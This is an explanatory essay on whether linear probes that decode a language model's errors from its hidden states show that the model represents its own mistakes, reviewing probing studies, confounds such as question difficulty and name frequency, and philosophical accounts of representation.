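# Does Linear Separability Show That a Language Model Represents Its Own Errors?

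## What is being asked when a probe finds a model's errors?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which anyone with access to the model's internals can record. Several research groups have fitted simple classifiers to these recordings and found that the classifiers can often tell wrong answers from right ones. The classifiers are separate from the model, though, and may pick up a pattern that the model's own computation never uses. Their success therefore doesn't show that the model itself represents its mistakes.

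In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked the open model Mistral-7b-Instruct which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. They asked 30 times, sampling a fresh answer each time. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", which is correct, once. The researchers had also trained a classifier to judge from hidden states whether an answer is right, and it scored Blaenavon highest of the 30 answers. So something in the model's hidden states set the right answer apart, even though the model almost always gave the wrong one.

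Orgad and colleagues picked this case to illustrate a success. On trivia questions of the same type, where the model mostly repeats one wrong answer but produces the right one at least once, choosing by classifier score gave the right answer 53% of the time. The model's default answer, which uses the most probable next word at each step, was right 11% of the time. The result is also only a ranking. Caerleon scored below Blaenavon, but this doesn't show that the classifier would have flagged Caerleon as an error if it had scored that answer alone.

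### Reading a hidden state, and changing one

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token position has a vector of numbers, and each layer in a stack updates that vector by adding its result to it. The hidden state, written h, is the vector at one position after one layer. Llama 2 7B, which appears in the early studies, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into probabilities for the next token. A hidden state can affect later text through the layers above it and through attention, which lets later positions take in information from earlier ones.

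A linear probe turns a hidden state into a single score:

s = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in h. The dot product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b shifts the total up or down. To fit w and b, researchers collect many of the model's answers, mark each as right or wrong against an answer key, and look for values that give wrong answers high scores and right answers low ones. (Orgad and colleagues use the opposite sign, so a high score means "correct".) Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. The usual fitting method is logistic regression, which *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) still describes as standard practice.

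Researchers then have to test the probe on held-out examples, which were not used to fit it. A probe with 4,096 weights can separate a few thousand examples under almost any labelling, including a meaningless one, so success on the training examples proves very little.

The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.7 each outscore all three right answers, and the one at 0.4 outscores two, so eight of the nine pairs are in the correct order. The AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so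 subtracting 0.3 from all of them would leave it unchanged. A high AUROC therefore does not mean that the scores will work as probabilities.

No cut-off perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones among those six, because the wrong answer at 0.4 scores below the right answer at 0.6. Two classes are linearly separable only when a flat boundary can divide them without a mistake. A label is linearly decodable when a linear probe predicts it better than chance on held-out examples. Most papers on model errors report this weaker property, and "separability" in this debate usually means something looser than the geometric definition. For Mistral-7b-Instruct on the trivia set, Orgad and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 at the last token of the answer, so it misordered about 15 of every 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

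Researchers can also change a hidden state through steering, which replaces h with h + αv while the model runs, where v is a chosen direction and α scales the change. A common choice of v is the average hidden state of one class minus the average of the other. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) mentions one such case, in which changing a linear "verbal uncertainty feature" reduced hallucinations, the field's term for confident false statements. Steering changes the probe's score from s to s + α(w·v), so the score changes whenever w·v is not zero, but the model's answer may stay the same. Researchers therefore always need to check the model's output too.

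### What "the model knows it is wrong" can mean

The phrase runs together three claims that call for different evidence:

1. An observer can decode the error from the model's hidden states.
2. The model's later computation uses the signal, so that changing the signal changes the output.
3. The model uses the signal as a sign of error.

Held-out accuracy can show that a probe decodes a signal from a model's hidden state, but not whether the model uses that signal. In the Welsh example, the researchers' weights w and b pick out a pattern in Mistral's hidden state, but the probe can fit even if no later layer responds to that pattern. A model could also use a signal stored in a form that no linear probe can read, so a failed probe does not show that the signal is absent.

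Showing that a model uses the signal requires changing the signal and checking whether the output changes. Even then, the model may not be using it as a sign of error. For example, the probe might be detecting how rare a place name was in the training text, and later layers might use rarity to determine whether the next words explain where the town is. Changing the signal would then change the text, but the model would be using the signal as a measure of rarity. For the strongest claim, the later computation would also have to respond to the signal in a way that fits a mistake, for instance by hedging or retracting the answer. Philosophical theories of representation differ over what exactly that requires.

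Orgad and colleagues do not distinguish these claims in places. They show that a probe can decode whether an answer is correct, but then describe answers that the model "internally considers as correct" and suggest that mechanisms favouring likely words may override mechanisms that promote truth. They offer this only as a possibility, but it assumes that some mechanism in the model uses the truth signal and is overridden. It could equally be that nothing downstream uses the signal, and the probe's accuracy would be the same in either case.

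### What the model might do, and what the probe might predict

A model that acted on a sign of error could express doubt ("Caerleon, though I am not certain"), abstain from naming a town, or correct its answer to "Blaenavon". Correction requires much more information than the other two, because ruling out Caerleon still leaves every other town in southeast Wales as a possible answer. Evidence that a model abstains when some internal signal is high is therefore not evidence that it could have given the right answer.

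Timing also limits the options. Orgad and colleagues get their best results from hidden states at the answer, and the model computes the hidden state at the last token of "Caerleon" only after that word is in the text, so a signal that appears only there comes too late to prevent the word. It could still lead the model to express doubt or retract the answer in the next sentence.

Probes also differ in the label that researchers train them on. Some labels mark whether the input is unfamiliar, meaning that the question concerns a person or place about which the model has learned little or nothing. Others mark whether a particular answer is wrong. These labels can easily disagree, because a model can repeat a popular misconception about a famous city or guess correctly about a village that it barely encountered in training. Comparing probe positions gives a rough idea of how much they overlap.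 Orgad and colleagues' probe predicted Mistral-7b-Instruct's errors on the trivia set with an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, compared with 0.85 at the answer. Much of what looks like recognition of a wrong answer is thus available before there is an answer. A probe can achieve a high AUROC by telling hard questions from easy ones, since the wrong and right answers being compared usually belong to different questions.

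The most demanding label for a probe to predict is the right answer itself. *Inside-Out* (2025) comes close to testing this. In all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of fact, a probe's scores identified right answers better than any score taken from the model's outputs, with an average gap of 57% for a Gemma model and 14% for a Llama model. But a probe that scores candidates can only score the answers it is given. It could favour Blaenavon because that answer turned up once in 30 draws. If the model had written "Caerleon" all 30 times, there would have been no right answer to rank.

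### Where the word "knows" came from

Three early works, all older than the current evidence, did the most to shape the vocabulary. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave probing its standard form. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image classifiers and compared these probes to thermometers, which measure something without disturbing it. In one of these networks, ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of validation images, and a probe on the last block misclassified 31%. They called this a rise in the "level" of linear separability, so the term has been used as a matter of degree from the start.

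Two of their observations matter for errors in language models. First, a deeper layer cannot hold more information about an image than the layer that feeds it, yet probes predict the image's class better from deeper layers, so a linear probe measures how accessible the information is. Second, in a small digit-recognition network with random weights, passing the image through the layers cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2% before any training, so a probe can do well without reflecting anything the network has learned. Their setting also had an advantage that later work lost. An image classifier ends in a linear layer that reads out the same classes the probes predict, so the network certainly uses that information at the end. Standard training of a language model to predict text does not add a final layer that reads out whether an answer is wrong.

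Probing spread quickly through language research between 2016 and 2019. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that this work produced a rich catalogue of information present in model activations, but they warn that researchers still need to consider what they can justifiably conclude from finding that information.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, whereas most later evidence comes from open models of 1 to 27 billion. The paper distinguishes two quantities. P(True) is the probability that a model gives to "True" when the prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability, predicted from the question alone, that the model will answer correctly. P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia. For an obscure question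 about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers placed the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

To obtain P(IK), however, they retrained the whole model with an added output. The result shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, but not what its hidden states contained before the retraining. They also conceded that P(IK) might only track how hard a question is for any model. To check, they compared two models trained on different data, using questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was 5 to 7 percentage points higher on the questions that it alone got right. This small difference is some evidence that P(IK) reflects information specific to each model.

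The title of Azaria and Mitchell (2023), *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, attributes knowledge to a model's hidden states rather than to the model. They fed 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics to two models, trained a classifier on the hidden states for five topics, and tested it on the sixth. With the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. The classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers, so these figures do not show whether the true and false sentences are linearly separable. The researchers had also prepared these sentences themselves. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote, accuracy was at most 64%, or 71% after the researchers tuned the cut-off.

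Azaria and Mitchell argued that predicting the next words well requires some internal notion of truth, because a model that has just generated the claim that the sun orbits the Earth is more likely to then generate text calling it an old misconception than a model that has generated the reverse. This goes beyond decoding to a hypothesis about what the model uses, but they did not test it by changing hidden states. They also pointed out that a model may produce a falsehood even if it can recognise it afterwards, because it cannot revise the tokens it has already generated. They proposed running their classifier alongside the model, so that the system could mark a suspect statement or delete it and generate another. The signal would then be useful to the reader even if the model did not use it on its own.

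Other researchers introduced linear classifiers for truth, and with them the stronger wording. *Truth is Universal* (2024), in reviewing that work, moves within two sentences from researchers who "constructed *linear* classifiers" to models that "possess an internal, linear representation of truthfulness". By 2025 the wording itself was disputed. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) states in its subtitle that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness.

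## How well do probes find errors, and what else could they be reading?

Recent probes typically reach an AUROC between about 0.73 and 0.95 on new questions from the dataset they were trained on. They could reach these scores without detecting an error signal, because hard questions, obscure names and low confidence all tend to accompany wrong answers, and a probe could be detecting any of those instead. Simpler predictors often do nearly as well as probes or better, although probes on the model's hidden states keep a small advantage on some factual questions.

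### Scores on current models

Orgad and colleagues tested probes on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets, and found that performance depended heavily on which token the probe read. On a set of maths problems, their probe for Mistral-7b-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.74 at the last token of the whole response and 0.92 at the last token of the answer. Their best predictor based on the model's logits, the scores it converts into next-token probabilities, reached 0.71.

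A probe fitted on one dataset worked on another only when both required similar skills, such as recalling facts. When the skills differed, as with recalling a fact and judging whether a film review is positive, the probe did no better than the output scores. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth. But the same result would follow if each probe had learned whatever happens to accompany errors in its own dataset.

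Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tried to predict errors before the model writes anything. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question in six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe weights were the difference between the mean hidden state for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the mean for those it got wrong. Probes fitted on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, also predicted errors on questions about which country a city is in (AUROC 0.73 to 0.88, depending on the model) and when a notable person was born (0.68 to 0.83). On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the probes scored only 0.50 to 0.60. The researchers describe this as a failure to transfer to mathematical reasoning, but it does not extend to all arithmetic, since the same probes scored 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums such as 5 plus 2.

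Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, ran a similar experiment on programming. Qwen3-4B-Instruct attempted 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests, and passed 40% of them on the first attempt. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, which tasks the model would pass.

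Probes detect some kinds of error much better than others, which these averages don't show. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question a model had answered wrongly, and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, their probe scored 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones. The probe was a small neural network, so these scores don't strictly measure linear decoding. A method that relies on disagreement between samples fell from 0.88 to 0.46, because self-consistent errors produce no disagreement.

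Self-consistent errors also make up a larger share of errors as models grow. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of inconsistent errors on the science questions dropped sharply with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A large model's errors may therefore be harder for a probe to detect, on the whole, than a small model's.

| Study | Model | Task | Probe reads | Probe AUROC | Best simpler predictor |
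|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | Mistral-7b-Instruct | Trivia | Answer | 0.85 | 0.75 (output scores) |
| Orgad and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Maths | Answer | 0.95 | 0.89 (output scores) |
| Cencerrado and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Trivia | End of question | 0.80 | 0.85 (text of the question) |
| Cencerrado and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Trivia | End of question | 0.83 | 0.76 (text of the question) |
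| Di Cicco | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Programming | End of prompt | 0.88 | 0.66 (prompt length) |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Science, inconsistent errors | End of response | 0.92 | 0.88 (disagreement between samples) |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Science, self-consistent errors | End of response | 0.79 | 0.63 (output probabilities) |

The last column matters as much as the one before it, because beating a predictor based on prompt length is much easier than beating one that uses the whole question. A wide lead in one row may therefore mean less than a narrow lead in another.

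### Why only held-out examples count

Suppose researchers record 100 prompts from a model with 2,304 numbers in each hidden state, which is the size in Gemma 2 2B. They then flip a coin for each prompt and label it heads or tails. To separate the two classes perfectly, a probe needs weights w that satisfy

w·h = +1 for every prompt labelled heads, and w·h = −1 for every prompt labelled tails.

This gives 100 equations in 2,304 unknowns. They have a solution whenever no hidden state in the set is a weighted sum of the others, which is nearly always true of so few points in so many dimensions. The same argument works for all 2^100 possible labellings, so it doesn't matter how the coin flips land.

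Thomas Cover proved a more general result in 1965. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment, such as three points on one line in a plane. The number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)].

For three points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is every possible labelling. For four points, it gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that a line can't separate are those that put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class. Every labelling is separable when N is at most d + 1, and exactly half are separable when N is 2(d + 1). With 2,304 dimensions, half are separable at 4,610 prompts.

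Many probing datasets are too small for strict linear separability to be evidence about the model. Di Cicco's has 444 tasks and 2,560 numbers per hidden state. With so few points in so many dimensions, a flat boundary could almost certainly split the tasks however they were labelled.

Held-out examples solve this problem, because a probe fitted to coin flips would score about 0.5 on new prompts. But the held-out examples have to be new. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports two mistakes that had inflated earlier results on the same model. In one, a random split put rows from the same source item in both the training and test sets. In the other, a probe that compared two answers learned to favour whichever came first, and the test always put the better answer first.

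*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this kind of memorisation. Its control task gives each distinct word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task, such as predicting a word's part of speech, minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scored 97% on the real task and 90% on the control, its selectivity would be only 7 points, and its high score on the real task would be weak evidence about what the hidden states represent.

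A control task for errors could label each question "right" or "wrong" at random and give all sampled answers to that question the same label. The probe would score about 0.5 on these labels if the split were clean, and well above 0.5 if answers to the same question had leaked into both the training and test sets. A score near 0.5 would rule out memorisation but not confounds such as difficulty or topic, because the random labels are unrelated to them. A probe that had learned only to recognise hard questions would do well on the real labels and score at chance on the random ones, so it would have high selectivity.

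### What else goes along with a wrong answer

**Difficulty.** Kirin tested whether a probe was only telling hard questions from easy ones. It used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its stack of layers four times for each token. The probe read the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, excluding attempts that had already stated an answer. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it had written. But on a second set of 1,164 puzzles, confidence combined with simple features of the question predicted errors about as well as the hidden states did. Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but the margin of error was too wide to tell whether the gain was real.

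Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty constant. In Kirin's comparison, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, so its scores depended on something besides difficulty. However, the sample was only 73 pairs, and the same test on GSM8K was inconclusive. Kirin also trained a separate language model to read the same 48 tokens, and it did about as well as the probe, which suggests that much of the information was already visible in the text. Orgad and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, choosing among 30 samples, so difficulty cannot explain their result either.

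A probe can appear to detect errors when it only detects a question's topic. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 geography questions wrong and 70 of 100 maths questions wrong. A probe that can only tell maths from geography would reach an AUROC of 0.81 on these 200 questions, counting ties as half, even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either subject.

Differences between topics can also hide a real signal. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) calculated, without training a probe, how widely the hidden states of a response spread out, which earlier work had linked to hallucination. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this measure detected large mistakes in multiplication with an AUROC of 0.92. When they pooled multiplication with historical dates and word counting, the AUROC fell to 0.57, because the spread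 differed more between topics than between right and wrong answers. They then compared each answer with nearby numbers, such as the same answer plus or minus 1, 2 or 5. On the smallest mistakes, this raised the pooled AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96.

Di Cicco controlled for prompt length in the programming result by fitting a straight line from prompt length to each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state and subtracting the line's prediction. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, while length alone gave 0.657, so most of the signal is not a linear effect of length. The signal could still reflect task difficulty. LiveCodeBench grades its tasks as easy, medium or hard, but Di Cicco did not control for these grades, so a probe that detected hard tasks might keep most of its score.

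A limit on answer length can affect which answers are labelled as errors. When Kirin limited solutions to GSM8K problems to 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be graded were correct. The shorter limit had probably cut off many of the solutions labelled as errors, and a probe could have predicted those errors by detecting which problems need long solutions.

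**Name frequency.** A model sees some names far more often than others in training. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* estimated this frequency from monthly Wikipedia page views and sorted the people and places in its questions into three groups. LLaMA-3-8B answered about 5% of questions correctly in the least-viewed group and 52% in the most-viewed one. A probe that measured only how familiar a name is would therefore predict errors well on a mixture of these two groups. Questions about made-up names can isolate this familiarity, because the model cannot have learned any facts about them.

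The extreme cases in Cencerrado and colleagues' data fit the explanation that the probe responds to fame. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B Instruct got right, the probe was most confident about those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. It was also very confident about A. A. Milne's, although the model answered 1892 instead of 1882.

**Output probabilities.** A probe can often detect how confident the model is, but anyone who can see the output probabilities can get that information without a probe. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured what hidden states add to a predictor that already uses the prompt, the text and format of the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples.

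In one task, models had to name entries from public catalogues of hacking techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier that did not exist. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.944. The baseline scored 0.989 without any hidden states, and adding them raised this only to 0.991. A predictor given only the identifier scored 0.983. The same identifier could appear in both the training and test sets, so a predictor could partly learn which ones were fake, and a probe on the hidden states at those tokens could do the same.

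Hidden states added more on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Adding them to a baseline that included the full response raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.808 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 0.822 to 0.850 for Qwen. These gains are modest but too consistent to dismiss as noise, so the hidden states contained some information about errors that Li and colleagues could not get from the outputs.

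### Are they the model's own errors?

Even a signal that survives all these controls may be about the question rather than the model. The hidden state at the end of a question depends only on the question's text and the model's weights. Any information in it about the question alone is also in the text, where a good enough reader could find it. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) makes the same point about whether models represent options they do not choose. In its main experiment, a probe on hidden states scored 0.020, while a baseline that had only the text and the model's choice scored 0.195.

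The text of a question cannot reveal which facts a particular model has learned. To test whether a probe detects this knowledge, researchers fit two probes to predict model A's errors, one using A's hidden states and the other using model B's. If the second does as well as the first, the signal is about which questions are generally hard. Text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to summarise a text's meaning, can replace B's hidden states. Kadavath and colleagues made an early, similar comparison of two models.

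Cencerrado and colleagues compared how well models' own hidden states and OpenAI embeddings predict the models' errors. On new trivia questions, the embeddings did better for five of the six models, all but the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. The ranking mostly reversed on other factual datasets. For questions about cities, hidden states scored 0.73 to 0.88 and embeddings scored 0.66 to 0.71. Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence of a real signal of a model's own competence. But they did not test another language model's hidden states, which might have transferred just as well, for instance by reflecting how famous each city is.

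Tan and colleagues did use other language models, and gave them the answer as well as the question. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states scored 0.825 at detecting that model's self-consistent errors. Probes on two 3-billion-parameter models, one from the Llama family, each scored about 0.813, and a probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874. Larger models are more likely to have learned the correct answer, so their hidden states can help reveal a mistake without holding any information about Qwen.

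*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough version of the test. It used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, an embedding model of similar size, three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. All the probes read only the question. A follow-up added a larger model, Qwen 3 32B. On the full factual test sets, Gemma was the only model whose own hidden states predicted its errors reliably better than any other model's did, by about 0.02. Gemma's hidden states were also usually better than those of the other outside models at predicting Llama's and Qwen's errors, so they may simply carry more information about the questions.

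Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was masking a private signal in each model's hidden states about its own errors. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so whatever predicts one model's errors will usually predict the other's too. They kept the same probes but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On two of the three factual datasets, probes on a model's own hidden states did reliably better than the best alternative for all four models, by 0.015 to 0.034. On the third, they did so only for Llama. They had no such advantage on maths problems, which suggests that a maths problem's structure determines how likely a model of this kind is to fail.

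The factual advantage is real but very small. Ashuach and colleagues also express each gap as a share of the distance to a perfect score, and for Gemma on TriviaQA a gap of 0.034 was 6.8% of that distance. These figures imply AUROCs of about 0.50 for the other model's hidden states and 0.53 for Gemma's own, so even the better probe was close to guessing on these questions. The selection also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If B's hidden states contain a signal of B's own success, the probe will have learned to treat it as a sign that A succeeds too, which is always wrong on these questions. Part of the gap may therefore come from B's signal misleading the probe rather than from A's signal helping. Either way, some information in the hidden states would be specific to one model.

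Ashuach and colleagues also review two 2025 studies whose findings are closer to the result on the full test sets. Seo, Lee and Yeo attributed much of the accuracy of such probes to superficial patterns in the questions. Xiao and colleagues found that a predictor trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as one made for a single model.

### Recall or truth?

A signal can be specific to a model and still not be about truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject. For example, a model might wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because it has learned the real association between Obama and Chicago.

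The researchers tested this with 12,293 fill-in-the-blank prompts. Whenever LLaMA-3-8B gave a wrong answer, they reran the prompt while blocking later tokens from taking in information from the subject's name. They called the error associated if this changed the model's next-token probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, and unassociated otherwise. There were 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

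A probe on the last token's hidden state separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. The results for Mistral-7B-v0.3 were similar, at 0.92 and 0.63. Because 84% of LLaMA's errors were unassociated, a probe could do well on the whole set while missing many associated errors. Associated errors were a larger share for well-known subjects, making up about 29% of all errors in the most-viewed group of names, compared with about 1% in the least-viewed group.

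Training the model to refuse had the same limit. After the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse prompts that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new prompts of that kind but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of prompts it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on prompts that led to associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new ones.

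Associated errors and correct answers overlap partly because the researchers selected associated errors for their dependence on the subject's name, which correct answers share. They acknowledge this and point out that changing the hidden states directly also affected both in similar ways. Their analysis also centres on the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the clearest signal in the answer itself.

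An AUROC of 0.69 is still better than chance. On the same associated errors, the probability of the answer scored 0.49 and the popularity of the name scored 0.48, so the hidden states must contain something that helps to identify these errors and that neither measure captures. The paper's results support "mainly recall" better than "only recall".

Ashuach and colleagues partly reply to this work, which they cite among the studies that cast doubt on a private signal of correctness. They argue that such doubts were premature because agreement between models can hide a private signal. But they explain the small factual advantage by saying that each model retrieves different facts from memory, which fits the recall account well. A model's hidden states could contain information about how its recall is going that other models' hidden states lack, and still look much the same whether the "Chicago"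 it recalls is right or wrong.

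## What would make a decodable signal a representation of error?

Hidden states contain some information about a model's errors, and a little of it seems specific to the model. Whether this amounts to a representation depends on what a representation has to do. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word, and sorts their standards into three levels. At the loosest level, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. The middle level also requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a form the system could use. The strictest level requires the system to actually use the information.

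Baker and colleagues don't rank these levels, because each suits a different kind of research. But a claim about a model's errors can be true at one level and false at another. When Mistral-7b-Instruct wrote "Caerleon" instead of "Blaenavon", something in its hidden state led a probe to score the answer lower. That signal counts as a representation at the loosest level but may not at the strictest.

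### Representation as information

On the information view, a hidden state represents whatever an observer could recover from it. The signal at "Caerleon" then represents the answer's wrongness because such signals vary with wrongness across many questions, regardless of what the later layers do with it.

This standard is most attractive when a model's output is unreliable. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find what models know even when they write something else. They took yes-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and recorded one hidden state with the answer "Yes" attached and another with "No". They subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and did the same for "No", so that a probe could not simply detect which word came last. Then they fitted a linear probe that gives each version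 a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". The fitting used no answer key. It looked for weights that minimise this quantity, averaged over the questions:

loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The right-hand term is small only when at least one probability is near 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

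Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with incorrectly answered questions. Most models resisted this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe could still recover right answers from UnifiedQA's hidden states when the model gave fewer of them. That information is useful for checking the model's answers, whether or not the model used it.

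Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, replied that this loss is not specific to knowledge. They proved that a probe can have a loss of exactly zero by tracking any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof does not show that fitting would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so they also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and fitted probes to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and in many runs they identified the added word every time. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice,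 the probes predicted that opinion.

These experiments count against the method more than against the claim that hidden states carry information about truth, since plots of Chinchilla's hidden states still showed the review's sentiment, though less prominently than the added word. But they also expose a weakness in the information view, on which the hidden state represents the sentiment, the word "Banana" and Alice's opinion equally, and nothing makes one of them the model's own judgement. Baker and colleagues describe the same difficulty with neurons in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a neuron carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and the texture of a surface, so on the information view it represents all three. By the same reasoning, the signal at "Caerleon" would represent wrongness, the rarity of the name and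 the difficulty of the question if it varies with all three.

### The cost of counting everything

A language model's hidden state is a fixed function of its input, including the words it has already written. Two different inputs almost never give the same 4,096 numbers, so a decoder of unlimited complexity could identify the question from the hidden state. It could then compute anything that follows from the question, such as how many vowels it contains. A decoder with a built-in encyclopaedia could also find the right answer and compare it with "Caerleon". If decodability were enough for representation, the hidden state would represent the error even in an untrained model with random weights.

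Sion therefore thinks the useful question is how a model organises the information in its input and whether it uses that information. Limiting the decoder is one way to start answering this. Baker and colleagues compare the problem to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone who has the key and the means to use it. Similarly, the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear decoder can read that information only after several more stages of processing in the brain.

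A linear probe is a reasonable stand-in for what a transformer's next layer could read, because each layer begins by applying fixed weights to the hidden state. Allowing only linear probes also rules out a decoder that finds errors by looking up the facts in an encyclopaedia. However, a successful linear probe shows only that the model could use the signal. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat whose brain activity carries easily decodable information about the texture of a maze's walls, even though that information makes no difference to how the rat finds the food.

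### Requiring the system to use the signal

*Is there a future for AI without representation? (2025)* contrasts a rock with a thermometer. Both carry information, but only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature. The paper also points out that, unlike information in this sense, a representation can be false. But a thermometer gets its function from the people who make and read it, and a probe could similarly give a hidden state a function for researchers. The dispute is over whether the state has such a function for the model.

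The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a way for a state to acquire a function without a designer. Some internal states are indicators, meaning they reliably vary with some condition. On his account, an indicator becomes a representation when learning recruits it to cause behaviour because of what it indicates. For example, a bird's visual system may already respond to orange wings. If eating an orange butterfly makes the bird sick, that response may start to make the bird refuse orange butterflies. The response then causes the refusal because it indicates orange wings.

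The signal at "Caerleon" qualifies only if training connected it to something Mistral does, such as expressing doubt, and did so because the signal correlates with errors. This could happen if, as Azaria and Mitchell argued, some notion of truth helps a model predict the next words. But the signal would fail Dretske's test if later layers didn't use it, or if they used it only because it correlates with rare names. If changing the signal changed the output, that would rule out the first possibility but not the second, since the test also depends on why the connection formed.

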